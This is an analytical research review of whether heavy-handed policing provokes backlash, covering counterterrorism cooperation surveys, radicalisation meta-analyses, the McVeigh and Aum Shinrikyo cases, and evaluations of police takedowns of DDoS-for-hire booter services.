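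In the survey by Tyler and colleagues, 53% of respondents believed that the police sometimes or often placed informants in mosques or community organisations. They were right, although the Associated Press stories did not appear until two years later. One in five said that concern about law enforcement had changed how they attended group prayers at least somewhat. This is some evidence of the chilling effect that the American privacy board could only predict for telephone surveillance.

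People who thought the police often carried out public searches or harassed Muslims rated the police as less fair, but belief in secret surveillance, such as informants and wiretaps, made almost no difference to those ratings. Perhaps this is because a search humiliates someone in front of others, while an informant is easier to ignore. But people who believed there was more secret surveillance also reported more discrimination in society as a whole, which was associated with less cooperation.

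Among people who did not think terrorism was a serious threat, those who saw more police intrusion viewed the police as less legitimate and cooperated with them less (a correlation of −0.26). Among those who did think it was serious, the correlation was only −0.08 and not significant. Fairness mattered about equally in both groups. A community may therefore accept intrusive measures against a threat it considers serious, provided that the police treat people fairly.

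The survey recorded what people said they would do, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had called the police. They point out that stated intentions usually correlate with later behaviour. But the interviewers asked about terrorism by telephone, and 51% of respondents believed that the police sometimes or often listened to calls or read emails in their community. Those most afraid of the police may have refused the interview or given safe answers. If so, the results would overstate cooperation and could misstate how much it depends on fairness.

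### London and Australia

The same three researchers repeated the survey with 300 Muslims in London in early 2010. *Mechanisms for Eliciting Cooperation in Counterterrorism Policing* (Huq, Tyler and Schulhofer, 2011) reports that perceived fairness again predicted both kinds of cooperation better than police effectiveness or the severity of the threat. But cooperation had no correlation with legitimacy. This fits poorly with Tyler's theory, in which fair treatment increases cooperation largely by making the police seem legitimate. Londoners who felt fairly treated seem to have been willing to help whether or not they considered the police legitimate.

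In a larger Australian survey in 2014, Muslim interviewers questioned 800 Muslims face to face in Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane, and asked more directly about being watched. Australia had by then passed 64 counterterrorism laws since 2001. Cherney and Murphy report in *Police and Community Cooperation in Counter-Terrorism* that three-quarters of respondents strongly felt that their community was a target. People who felt more targeted trusted the police less and were less willing to work with them or report suspicious activity.

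When Cherney and Murphy added perceived fairness to the analysis, the coefficient linking feeling targeted to distrust shrank from −0.32 to −0.08. They suggest that fair treatment can largely offset the harm done by feeling targeted. But the coefficient linking fairness to trust was 0.76, so high that the two sets of questions may have measured nearly the same attitude. The response rate was also only 18%, and people wary of outsiders were probably among those who declined.

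Murphy, Madon and Cherney (2017) found in *Promoting Muslims' cooperation with police* that fairness mattered more to respondents who doubted the legitimacy of the police or of the counterterrorism laws. This is encouraging for police forces enforcing an unpopular law. In *Reporting threats of terrorism*, Murphy, Cherney and Teston found that respondents were much more willing to report ordinary crimes than terrorist threats, although the same attitudes predicted both. Police may therefore have the most to lose on terrorism, which people are already more reluctant to report. All this Australian work seems to use the same 800 interviews, so agreement among the studies is weaker evidence than agreement among separate surveys.

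The Australian Federal Police's community liaison team is an example of what fairer practice could involve. It helps mosques apply for grants and prepares pilgrims for questioning at airports. After major arrests, team members meet Muslim organisations to explain what happened and answer questions. They do not ask for information about suspects, because they think this would destroy the trust they are trying to build. Cherney and Murphy did not test whether Muslims who had met the team felt differently about the police.

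Courtesy may not be enough if people think the police have no right to do something at all, such as record a conversation in a café. Ali, Murphy and Cherney (2024), in *Counter-terrorism measures and perceptions of police legitimacy*, therefore also consider whether Muslims think officers stay within the limits of their authority.

### Distrust and political violence

Being unwilling to help the police is very different from being willing to attack. The best summary of the evidence on willingness to attack is *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), a review for the Campbell Collaboration. It combines 127 studies of Islamist, right-wing, left-wing and other kinds of extremism, covering about 350,000 people in wealthy, mostly democratic countries.

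The review separates radical attitudes (supporting or justifying political violence), radical intentions (being willing to take part in it) and radical behaviour (having done so). The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, all worded so that a positive number means more radicalisation.

| Factor | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of injustice | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
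| Unfair treatment by legal institutions | 0.08 (not significant) | – | – |
| Low trust in institutions | 0.17 | – | – |
| Seeing the law or authorities as illegitimate | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Low self-control | 0.25 | – | 0.28 |
| Criminal history | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Recent police contact | 0.30 | – | – |
| Previous imprisonment | – | – | 0.63 |

People who feel wronged or consider the law illegitimate are somewhat more likely to support or commit political violence, as defiance theory predicts. But ordinary risk factors for crime predict behaviour better. Judging by squared correlations, seeing the law as illegitimate accounts for about 3% of the variation in behaviour, and having a criminal record accounts for about 12%. The figures for behaviour come from few samples, only two for illegitimacy. They also include political violence less serious than terrorism, so they may be a poor guide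 to people who want to kill on a large scale.

The high figures for police contact and imprisonment could be evidence of a backlash against these state actions, but they could just as easily arise because police stop, and courts imprison, people who were already breaking the law.

Research on young people gives similar results. *Risk factors for (violent) radicalization in juveniles* (Emmelkamp, Asscher and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies and found small effects for perceived unfair treatment and for seeing the authorities as illegitimate, and a larger effect for believing in the superiority of one's own group. *Protective factors against extremism and violent radicalization in youth* (Duindam, van Loon and Lösel, 2025) used 41 studies with 55,563 participants to look for factors that seem to protect young people. The correlation between procedural justice and extremism was −0.11, close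 to the figure for good contact with other groups (−0.10) and about half that for school achievement (−0.21).

Studies of convicted terrorists are rarer. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* (Gómez, Atran and colleagues, 2022) used interviews in 35 Spanish prisons to compare 57 jihadists with 220 other male inmates, including gang members and non-jihadist Muslims. The jihadists were more willing to make sacrifices for their values, and the researchers link this to a stronger sense of injustice and discrimination. But the injustice they felt was about their own sentences, so it cannot have caused the crimes that put them in prison. The interviewers asked about sacrifices such as losing prison income or contact with family, because earlier questions about dying and killing had made some prisoners uneasy.

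### From radical opinions to violent acts

Even a strong link between unfair policing and radical opinions would be weak evidence about the number of attackers. Wolfowicz and colleagues estimate that less than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever commit political violence. If teachers referred every pupil with radical beliefs to Prevent, and nobody else, at least 99 of every 100 referrals would still be for pupils who would never carry out an attack.

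Suppose that half of a population considers the police unfair and that 5% of the whole population holds radical opinions. If the correlation between the two were 0.11, about 74 in every 1,000 people who consider the police unfair would hold radical opinions, nearly three times the 26 in every 1,000 among the rest. A small correlation can therefore go with a large relative difference when the outcome is rare.

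If we also assume that unfair policing causes the whole difference, alienating 1,000 people would create 48 more radicals. If fewer than 1% of those radicals acted, the police would add less than one attacker for every 2,000 people they alienated. The true figure is probably much lower, since part of the correlation must have other causes and the newly radicalised may be less committed than other radicals. Even so, a policy that alienated a million people could in principle add a few hundred violent offenders, most of them unlikely to attempt mass murder.

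It is unknown whether unfair policing causes any of the difference. Of the 206 samples in the Campbell review, 186 came from studies that measured everything at one time. People who call the police unfair may be more radical because the police radicalised them, or because people who already hate the government judge the same traffic stop more harshly than others do. A third factor, such as discrimination at work, could also make someone both distrust the police and sympathise with extremists. The surveys on cooperation have the same weakness, and Cherney and Murphy acknowledge that theirs does not demonstrate causation.

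Studies that follow the same people over time would give better evidence, as would experiments that change how police treat one group and compare it with another, but both are rare. *Predictors of Political Violence Outcomes among Young People* (Jahnke, Abad Borger and Beelmann, 2022) gathered 422 correlations from studies that measured young people once, but found only seven studies that followed young people over time and one that tested an intervention. The exposure of the Demographics Unit in 2011 could have provided a better test if researchers had interviewed the same New Yorkers before and after they learned that the police had been listening.

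## Oklahoma City and Aum Shinrikyo: two mass attacks compared

Surveys reach many people who distrust the police, but almost never someone who goes on to commit mass murder, so most of what researchers know about such people comes from individual cases. Two of the best documented are from 1995. On 20 March, members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. On 19 April, a former American soldier named Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal office building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. McVeigh said he was retaliating for violent raids by federal agents. Aum, by contrast, had been committing murders for more than five years while the police mostly left it alone.

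### Ruby Ridge and Waco

Randy Weaver, a white supremacist who lived in a remote cabin at Ruby Ridge, Idaho, had failed to appear in court on a weapons charge. In August 1992, US marshals watching the cabin ran into his 14-year-old son and a family friend, both armed. The boy and a marshal died in the shooting that followed. The next day an FBI sniper, aiming at the friend, killed Weaver's wife. *Grey Sunset* (Kubic and Meacham, 2016), a memoir by two retired FBI officials, reports that Justice Department reviews found no reason to think he had shot her intentionally or unlawfully. But a court acquitted Weaver of everything except missing his court date, and the government paid his family $3.1 million.

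In February 1993, agents of the ATF, the federal firearms bureau, raided a ranch near Waco, Texas, that belonged to a religious sect called the Branch Davidians. They were searching for illegally converted rifles. Four agents and six Davidians died. The FBI then surrounded the ranch for 51 days. On 19 April, armoured vehicles punched holes in the main building and pumped in tear gas, and fire broke out a few hours later. *The History of the Oklahoma City Bombing*, published by the ADL, an American organisation that monitors extremism, puts the deaths that day at 76, many of them children. It concludes that the Davidians probably started the fires. But television viewers had watched military vehicles break into a building full of families.

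### What moved McVeigh

McVeigh had no personal tie to the victims of either siege, so his reaction is an example of what Sherman called general defiance, anger at the punishment of other people. Much of the evidence of his motive predates the bombing, which makes it unusually good. *United States of America v. Timothy James McVeigh* (Ebel, 1998), the appeal judgment, summarises what prosecutors proved at trial. Around September 1994, McVeigh wrote to his friends Michael and Lori Fortier that he and Terry Nichols, whom he knew from the army, had decided to take action against the government because of Waco. He later told the Fortiers he would bomb a federal building on the anniversary of the fire and hoped to set off a general uprising. He believed the orders for Waco had come from the building he chose, and he considered everyone who worked there guilty by association.

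Both sides at McVeigh's trial relied on this motive, the prosecution to prove his guilt and the defence to argue against a death sentence. The jurors sentenced him to death, but they unanimously accepted that he believed federal agents were responsible for all the deaths at Waco and that he feared a police state. The judge refused to hear new evidence on whether the government had acted wrongly, because only McVeigh's beliefs were relevant to his sentence. Backlash also depends mostly on what people believe the government did. If the Davidians started the fires, McVeigh was partly avenging something the government had not done.

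*McVeigh's Apr. 26 Letter to Fox News* (McVeigh, 2001), written on death row, describes the bombing as retaliation for many raids, "including, but not limited to, Waco", and as a pre-emptive strike on agents who, he said, had become soldiers. It also compares the bombing to American bombing of government buildings abroad. McVeigh wrote that he had waited two years for the courts, Congress and the president to correct the abuses. He exaggerated the wait, since he had decided on violence about a year and a half after the Waco fire, and he had an obvious interest in presenting himself as a patient soldier. But the jurors accepted that he sincerely believed nobody had been held accountable for Ruby Ridge or Waco. Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, did not tell the Senate that the Ruby Ridge operations had been "terribly flawed" until October 1995, six months after the bombing.

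Other things had pushed McVeigh towards violence before either siege. As a young man he read *The Turner Diaries*, a novel about a white revolution in which the hero blows up an FBI building. He failed to get into the Special Forces and came home to menial jobs. In early 1992, months before Ruby Ridge, he asked in a letter to his local newspaper whether a civil war was imminent. Michelle Rauch, a student reporter, interviewed him outside Waco in March 1993, while he was selling anti-gun-control bumper stickers. According to her trial testimony, reproduced by Famous Trials, he said people should prepare to defend themselves against government control. But he was calm, and he complained about the raid on the grounds that the local sheriff should have served the warrant. The fire came three weeks after the interview appeared, and according to the ADL, McVeigh became obsessed with it.

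The lawyer Jeffrey Toobin, whose book on McVeigh draws on the defence team's records, also stresses the 1994 federal ban on assault weapons. *Trumpism echoes Timothy McVeigh's right-wing extremism, 30 years after the Oklahoma bombing* (Cantrell, 2025) summarises Toobin's account, in which the ban was the final straw. McVeigh wrote, "When the guns are outlawed, I become an outlaw." This suggests that a restriction that injures nobody can add to a grievance. But McVeigh had already spent a year brooding over the 76 deaths at Waco, so his case cannot show what a ban would do by itself.

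Millions of people saw Waco burn and many were furious, but very few reacted as McVeigh did, and the uprising he wanted never came. But the sieges at Ruby Ridge and Waco had also prevented little violence, as far as anyone knows. The first began with a missed court date and the second with a search for weapons. When a measure prevents so little violence, a single new attacker who kills 168 people is enough to make it harmful overall.

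The Fortiers knew about the plot and told nobody. Michael refused to help build the bomb, but Lori helped McVeigh make a false driving licence. Kubic and Meacham write that Ruby Ridge and Waco had radicalised Michael Fortier too. Anger at the government may have made McVeigh a bomber and also kept the Fortiers from warning the FBI, though friendship or fear could also explain their silence.

### The militia movement

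Private armed groups that called themselves militias began to appear in late 1993 and spread quickly. The ADL considers their emergence directly related to the sieges, and some early organisers had been personally involved in one or the other. The timing fits, but there were other causes. The end of the Cold War had left anti-communist groups looking for a new enemy, and many of them settled on the federal government. The 1993 waiting period for buying handguns and the assault weapons ban convinced others that the government meant to disarm them.

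Nobody has reliable figures for this growth, and the ADL gives no number of groups or members. Militias had no reason to publish membership lists, so outsiders could count only the groups they noticed. Police and journalists looked much harder after Oklahoma City, so a count that began in 1995 could rise even if membership stayed the same. Even an accurate count would consist mostly of people who never attacked anyone.

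### The Freemen standoff

At Waco, the FBI gradually lost interest in negotiating and turned to pressure, such as keeping the Davidians awake. In 1994 it set up the Critical Incident Response Group, which brought together negotiators, behavioural specialists and assault teams. Investigators also found that the bureau had no system for using outside experts in a crisis, according to the University of Virginia School of Medicine's *About CIAG*. The bureau created a post to deal with such experts.

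The new approach faced a major test in Montana in 1996. The Freemen, an armed group who denied that the federal government had any authority, had tried to pass more than $40 million in bogus cheques and had threatened to hang a sheriff. An undercover agent spent nine months winning their trust. On 25 March he lured the group's two main leaders to a hilltop out of sight of their ranch houses, and other agents arrested them there. The FBI then kept a discreet watch on the roads and waited for the rest to come out.

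The FBI consulted almost four dozen outside experts, but far-right intermediaries seem to have been the key to ending the standoff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Found Rightists Key to Ending Montana Standoff*. One was Kirk Lyons, a lawyer with ties to white supremacists who had represented survivors of Waco. The FBI agreed to his suggestion to fly one of the besieged men to see a jailed leader and then return him to the siege. The last 16 people surrendered on 13 June, after 81 days, without a shot being fired.

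The standoff gave the far right no martyrs. A state senator who had tried to mediate dismissed most of the Freemen as "nothing but criminals trying to escape prosecution", according to The Spokesman-Review. The publisher of a far-right newspaper told the Los Angeles Times that the FBI's use of intermediaries had divided the movement.

But the patient approach used 633 agents, according to Government Executive's *Freeh vs. Freemen* (1996), and gave the group time to grow. The county's prosecutor had first asked for federal help more than a year before the siege. While the FBI planned the arrests, the number of people at the ranches grew from 10 to 26, and over 800 people attended classes in Montana at which the Freemen taught their methods of fraud.

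The new methods probably helped bring about the peaceful ending, but the Freemen were also easier to deal with than the Davidians, because the FBI already had their leaders in custody and nobody had died on the first day. In 2016 the bureau again waited out armed protesters, this time at a wildlife refuge in Oregon. The Butler Eagle's *Ranching standoff in Oregon ends* reported that the occupation ended after 41 days and one death. Some critics thought the FBI had been too easy on the occupiers. Nobody can tell whether this restraint prevented another Oklahoma City, because there is no way to identify people who would have become attackers but didn't.

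The FBI still infiltrated the Freemen, arrested the group's leaders and prosecuted their crimes, but it gave up the armoured assault.

### What Japanese police knew about Aum

Shoko Asahara founded Aum in 1984 as a yoga school. In 1989 it gained legal recognition as a religious body, and the families of recruits told police that it was kidnapping and beating people. That November, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the group's opponents, along with his wife and baby son. An Aum badge turned up in their home, but the police arrested nobody. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, lists more than a dozen further crimes and warning signs before the subway attack. Aum began developing chemical weapons in 1993.

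On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, near the lodgings of three judges who were about to rule in a fraud case against Aum. Seven people died and hundreds were injured. The judges fell ill and postponed their ruling, as Aum had intended. Police first suspected a local man who kept chemicals at home.

The police took some action after that. Schreiber (2026) reports in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?* that officers traced purchases of raw materials for sarin to an Aum front company within a month. In October a detective disguised as a hiker took soil from around the group's buildings, and by mid-November government chemists had found traces of sarin in it. A national newspaper reported this on its front page on 1 January 1995, but the police still did not raid Aum. Over the winter Aum members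 killed one man with another nerve agent and badly injured the head of an association of Aum's victims.

### Why the police held back

In the 1920s and 1930s, the Japanese state persecuted new religions that it could not control. In 1935 the authorities raided one of the largest, Omotokyo, arrested its leaders and destroyed its buildings. The constitution adopted after the Second World War guaranteed religious freedom, and officials became wary of anything that resembled the earlier persecution. Dorman (2004), in *SCAP's Scapegoat*, calls this wariness a taboo and argues that it owed much to the 1947 arrest of the leaders of another new religion, Jiu. Aum also made critics hesitate by filing over 60 lawsuits within 18 months of its recognition.

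Other scholars Dorman cites put less weight on religion. One argues that Japan's security agencies had been built to fight Cold War terrorism and could hardly imagine a religious group as a terrorist threat. The two explanations are compatible, and nobody has shown how much each contributed. If the taboo mattered, heavy-handed policing harmed Japan half a century later, because repression had made police action suspect against any religion, including one that was killing people.

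Japanese experts told the Senate staff that inaction had given Aum a "delusion of invincibility" and encouraged worse crimes. They said this with hindsight, but the sequence of events supports them. Aum committed its first known murders long before the police put it under serious pressure, so anger at harsh policing cannot explain how the violence began. Reader (2012) thinks in *Globally Aum* that Asahara's failure to win the following he wanted was a significant cause. Some of Aum's members may have been close to Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the attackers whom no grievance explains. Aum also treated ordinary legal opposition as an attack, murdering a lawyer and using gas against judges.

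Aum Shinrikyo's history strongly supports prevention, but not heavy-handed prevention. The police had complaints of kidnapping, a missing family and, later, laboratory results that all pointed to Aum, so they did not need to watch every religion in Japan. A prompt search based on ordinary criminal law would have been targeted.

### When a planned raid brings an attack forward

By March 1995, the police were preparing to search Aum's buildings for a notary whom the group had kidnapped. On 16 March a weekly magazine reported that a showdown was near. Asahara and his deputies found out about the planned raid and, according to evidence described to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, decided that an attack in Tokyo would disrupt the investigation and give them time to flee or destroy evidence. On 20 March, members released sarin on five trains heading for the government district.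 The initial death toll was 12, and Schreiber gives a later toll of 14. Thousands were injured.

The planned raid led Aum to attack sooner, but it created no attackers. Aum had already used sarin on a city and was willing to do so again.

Whether the police should go ahead in such a situation depends on three chances. A raid is safer than further delay if

chance the group learns of it × chance it then strikes first < chance it attacks during the delay

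If, for example, there is a 50% chance of a leak and a 40% chance that a group with warning will attack before the police arrive, the raid carries a 20% risk. For a group like Aum in late 1994, the risk of waiting was probably much higher. For a group with no plan to attack anyone, the risk of waiting is close to zero, so even a small chance of a violent response counts against a raid. The ATF went to Waco to look for illegal weapons, not to stop a known plot. The formula assumes that a surprise raid will stop the group, which is too optimistic for a large organisation, but it does show the value of secrecy.

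Fear of the police may also have made the Tokyo attack less deadly. In July 1994, neighbours complained of a strange smell near Aum's compound. Aum refused to let the police in, and they did not pursue the matter. But the Senate staff suggest that the visit frightened Aum into destroying the equipment it had used in Matsumoto. In Tokyo, Aum had to rely on a cruder method and a poorly made batch of sarin. Weapons experts told the staff that tens of thousands of people could otherwise have died.

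The police had been slow to act before the attack, but by early September they had carried out over 500 raids and arrested 398 members, including almost the entire leadership. Members who were still free tried twice more to release poison gas at stations, in May and July, and sent a letter bomb that maimed an official. Both gas attempts failed, and Aum never carried out another mass attack. The crackdown did not frighten the remaining members into stopping, so it succeeded mainly by detaining members and depriving them of the means to attack.

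### The limits of two cases

McVeigh's case shows that violent enforcement can give a man a motive for mass murder, and Aum's shows that a group can use years of police restraint to prepare for it. Neither case shows how often this happens. People remember Waco and Aum because disaster followed. To estimate the risks, a researcher would also need to count the raids that provoked nobody and the strange, secretive groups that the police ignored and that never hurt anyone, but no such count exists for the United States or Japan.

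The two cases also differ in too many ways to serve as a controlled comparison. The Oklahoma City bomber was an individual with a few helpers, while Aum was an organisation with $1 billion in assets, by the Senate staff's estimate. Anyone deciding how to respond to recent attacks on AI companies could cite Waco to argue for restraint or Aum to argue for acting quickly, but neither case is enough to show which response would be better.

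American officials have already drawn too much from the Aum case. According to Reader, many of them came to expect a new era of chemical and biological terrorism after the subway attack. In July 1995 the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator said that such attacks were now likely to happen repeatedly, and the government spent heavily on preparing for them. A few scholars objected that conventional weapons remained the greater danger, but they had little influence. On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people with hijacked aircraft. Specialists have since debated whether the attention to Aum's methods led the United States to underestimate older ones.

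## Police action against services that sell denial-of-service attacks

Researchers can count denial-of-service attacks, unlike the raids that did not produce another McVeigh. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working, and monitoring systems record tens of thousands of these attacks every week. Police have acted against the people who sell and buy them many times since 2015. Each action has a date, so researchers can use the weekly counts to see how far attacks fell, for how long, and whether they then rose above their old level.

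Many denial-of-service attacks come from "booters", websites that carry them out for anyone who pays, typically $10 to $20 a month. The usual customer is young, has little technical skill and wants to knock an opponent out of an online game. Some teenagers have used booters to disrupt school exams. Most of the use is illegal, although many operators say they only help clients test their own servers.

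Using a booter resembles misusing AI in that the customer buys a tool instead of learning a skill. The comparison is weaker on motives. Most booter attacks do little damage, and the behavior of people who cheat at games is a poor guide to how someone who wants to kill thousands would behave.

### Arrests, sentences and takedowns from 2016 to 2018

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured attacks in two ways. One was a network of decoy servers that look useful to booter operators and record the intended victims but pass on no harmful traffic. The other was the running totals of attacks that booters publish on their websites to impress customers. Operators could make these totals up, and a few clearly did, but most of the totals varied as real counts do and dropped in the same weeks as the decoys' counts.

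The researchers then fitted a regression to the decoy data from June 2016 to April 2019. In plain terms, it works like this:

expected attacks in a week = starting level × growth since the start × seasonal factor × event factor

Attacks grew by about 1% a week, which compounds to nearly 70% a year. The seasonal factor allows for school holidays, when attacks increase. An event factor of 0.7 means attacks were 30% below the level expected from growth and season. Five events coincided with significant falls.

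| Event | Fall in attacks (95% interval) | Duration | Fall × duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% (25–33%) | 13 weeks | 3.9 weeks of attacks |
| Sentence in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | 24% (25–32%)† | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% (12–30%) | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentence in the Mirai case, October 2018 | 40% (34–46%) | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
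| FBI operation against 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% (27–37%) | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

†As published; the regression coefficient implies an interval of about 15–32%.

The last column gives a rough total for each event. The December 2018 operation prevented about as many attacks as would normally occur in 3.2 weeks, or 6% of a year's attacks. By the break-even formula, a 7% increase in the number of attackers over that year would have cancelled the gain.

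The results for court sentences are the least convincing. In April 2017 a British court gave a 19-year-old two years' detention for running a service that customers had reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks, and no significant fall in attacks followed. Attacks did fall around the sentences in the vDOS case and the case over Mirai, a program behind some of the largest attacks then on record. In a later paper, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021) attributed those falls to other disruptions, such as large booters closing temporarily for unrelated reasons. They also counted 45 arrests in five campaigns, but three of the campaigns, with 38 of the arrests, had no significant effect. Booter operators told the researchers that they rarely noticed court cases and assumed that the people caught had made avoidable mistakes.

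Attacks stayed down longer after broader disruption. HackForums, a large forum for amateur hackers, closed its booter section after an FBI agent telephoned the owner, and sellers lost their main place to advertise. Attacks were reduced for 13 weeks, but the closure may not be the only cause. In early December, during that period, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people and cautioned 101 in a joint action against booter customers.

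The December 2018 operation took seven working booters offline, and the FBI arrested three operators. It also disrupted other booters, because many small ones resell capacity from a few large ones. One operator told interviewers that 70% of his capacity came from other sites. A man who had managed servers for a booter said he quit after the operation because the tedious work was no longer worth the risk.

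Other operators had prepared for a seizure. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that one seized booter was back among the world's million most visited sites three days after the seizure, using a new domain name that had been registered since June but left unused.

How Collier and colleagues chose their events limits what their 2019 results can show about backlash. They looked for periods when attacks dropped well below the expected level and matched each drop to something in the news. With more than a dozen police actions and court cases in five years, some matches could be coincidences. They also searched the worldwide total only for falls, so they could have missed a rise after a police action.

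### Warning adverts

From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts to warn young people in Britain who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks were measured on an index set at 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the trend in attacks on British targets had a slope of 3.2, compared with 5.3 for American targets. While the adverts ran, the British slope fell to −0.1 and the American one rose to 6.8. Growth in Britain resumed in August, after a large spike. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

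Collier and colleagues' explanation is that the adverts put off newcomers but not existing customers, who had no need to search for a booter. But their interviews suggest that most customers buy a few attacks and then stop. With such high turnover, attacks should have fallen within months if the adverts had stopped most newcomers. The number of attacks stayed flat instead, which suggests that the adverts put off just enough people to offset the growth.

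Police forces elsewhere in Europe later copied the idea, which allowed a fairer test. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven campaigns in six countries in 2021 and 2022. (A distributed denial-of-service, or DDoS, attack uses many computers at once.) They compared the change in attacks on each country with the change in similar countries that ran no adverts, which removes any trend common to both.

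Five of the seven campaigns had no significant effect, with estimates ranging from a 27% fall in Denmark to a 14% rise in Finland. In the other two, attacks fell by 36% in Portugal and rose by 30% during the second of two Dutch campaigns. The Dutch rise is the only result that looks like a backlash, but the earlier Dutch campaign, also aimed at young gamers, showed no clear effect. Each estimate also relies on only three or four comparison countries, which the researchers chose partly because their earlier trends matched those of the country with the campaign, so one significant result in each direction is weak evidence that campaigns either reduce or increase attacks.

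The trials could also have missed a real effect. The decoys record the victim's location but not the attacker's. In the leaked records of one booter, 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that share is typical, adverts that halved attacks by people in the Netherlands would reduce attacks on Dutch targets by only about 24%. The Norwegian campaign also ended early, because Google suspended the advertising account for allegedly breaking its rules.

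Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest another explanation. The NCA was also visiting young people at home to warn them, and those visits, alone or combined with the adverts, may have led to the British result. Police still use adverts despite the doubts. Europol, the EU's police agency, includes them in what it calls the "prevention phase" of its campaign against booters, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026).

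### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI and its partners seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those operating. American prosecutors charged six people, and the NCA arrested an 18-year-old. The NCA had also set up fake booters that accepted registrations and then showed customers a warning. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized 13 more domains. These belonged to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December.

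*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the results in four sets of attack data: two from decoy networks, one from customers of the security company Netscout, and one from the booters' own totals. The December takedown cut attacks by 20–40% for about six weeks at most. That reduction equals 1.2 to 2.4 normal weeks of attacks, less than the smaller operation of 2018 achieved.

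Even this probably overstates the takedown's effect, and Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so they ran the same test on Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown. In one decoy network, the coefficients imply that attacks fell 37% in 2021 and 39% in 2022. In Netscout's data on the type of attack most associated with booters, they imply falls of 18% and 16%. The other two datasets show a significant fall only in 2022, which is the best evidence that the takedown itself had an effect.

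The May takedown had no significant effect in any of the four datasets. Counts from the two decoy networks vary so much that a large rise or fall could go undetected. The booters' own totals are steadier, so a change of more than about 9% in either direction is unlikely.

Determined operators were soon back online after a domain seizure. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 returned, half of those within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May returned, typically within two days. But the returning sites had lost 80–90% of their visitors. People who relied on a bookmark or a search engine may not have found the new domain, and three-quarters of the IP addresses that visited one seized site never visited another.

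The seized booters had lost most of their visitors, but attacks still recovered in six weeks. This was partly because the two largest booters, which accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks, survived both takedowns. New small services also appeared. Some former customers may have moved to these, much as a person refused by one AI company could switch to an open-weight model.

Police have continued to seize booters, and some booters have continued to return. NightmareStresser lost a domain in 2022 but still advertised itself as the "longest-running" service of its kind in 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* that the US Justice Department seized it that September. In April, police from more than 20 countries had seized over 50 other domains and identified about 75,000 customers.

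### Whether attacks rebounded beyond their old level

If a takedown angers people into attacking, the number of attacks should rise above the level it would have reached without the takedown, while displacement should only return it to that level. In 2023, attacks in one decoy network rose above their level before the December takedown, but ordinary growth could have caused this without any backlash. If attacks start at 100,000 a week and grow by 1% a week, as they did before 2019, they will reach about 110,000 after ten weeks. Vu and colleagues estimated how far attacks fell during the disruption but did not test whether later attacks exceeded the trend.

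The evidence for displacement is stronger. In the 2018 data, when one booter closed, others reported more attacks. After the FBI's operation that December, one surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market. Displacement had limits, because a small service can fail when thousands of new customers arrive at once.

The clearest sign of backlash came from the Netherlands. Dutch police had led the investigation of Webstresser, then the largest booter, and arrests followed in four other countries in April 2018. Over the next few weeks, attacks fell in most of the countries studied, but attacks on Dutch targets rose by 146% and stayed high for four weeks. Collier and colleagues presume that these were reprisals against the police. This is plausible because an ordinary shift to other booters would not have affected the Netherlands in particular.

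Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, but the country received only 2–3% of the world's attacks, so the rise added about 3–4% to the worldwide total, which still fell by 21%. The rise also does not show that anyone new had joined in, because a few angry customers or operators with access to another booter could have launched thousands of attacks. Most of the apparent backlash may have been existing attackers choosing a different target for a month.

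### What customers and operators said

If police action had made booter customers more hostile, some would probably have said so to each other. For their 2021 paper, Collier and colleagues searched about 1.8 million messages from booters' chat channels and interviewed nine operators. Customers talked about games, boredom and showing off. Many looked down on the activity, and one wrote that "Denial of service is for kids". They also thought the police had no interest in them, which had usually been true until then.

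Vu and colleagues read 1,704 posts on HackForums and over 34,000 Telegram messages from before and after the later takedowns. They found more fear of arrest than five years earlier, when users had mocked the police as incompetent. Some warned each other about the NCA's fake booters. One operator called his illegal income risky and unsustainable the day after the December seizures, and another put his source code up for sale. The researchers took these messages as signs that people were leaving the market, though only two of the 23 operators who never returned said they were giving up.

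These conversations are imperfect evidence of motives, because NCA officers were posting on HackForums and people who planned revenge had good reason to discuss it elsewhere. Still, the messages are consistent with the attack data. In Sherman's theory, defiance depends on a sense of unfairness. Booter customers may have disliked the police, but few seem to have thought they had a right to disrupt a stranger's game. They also had no common cause, so the arrest of one customer gave the others little reason to feel attacked.

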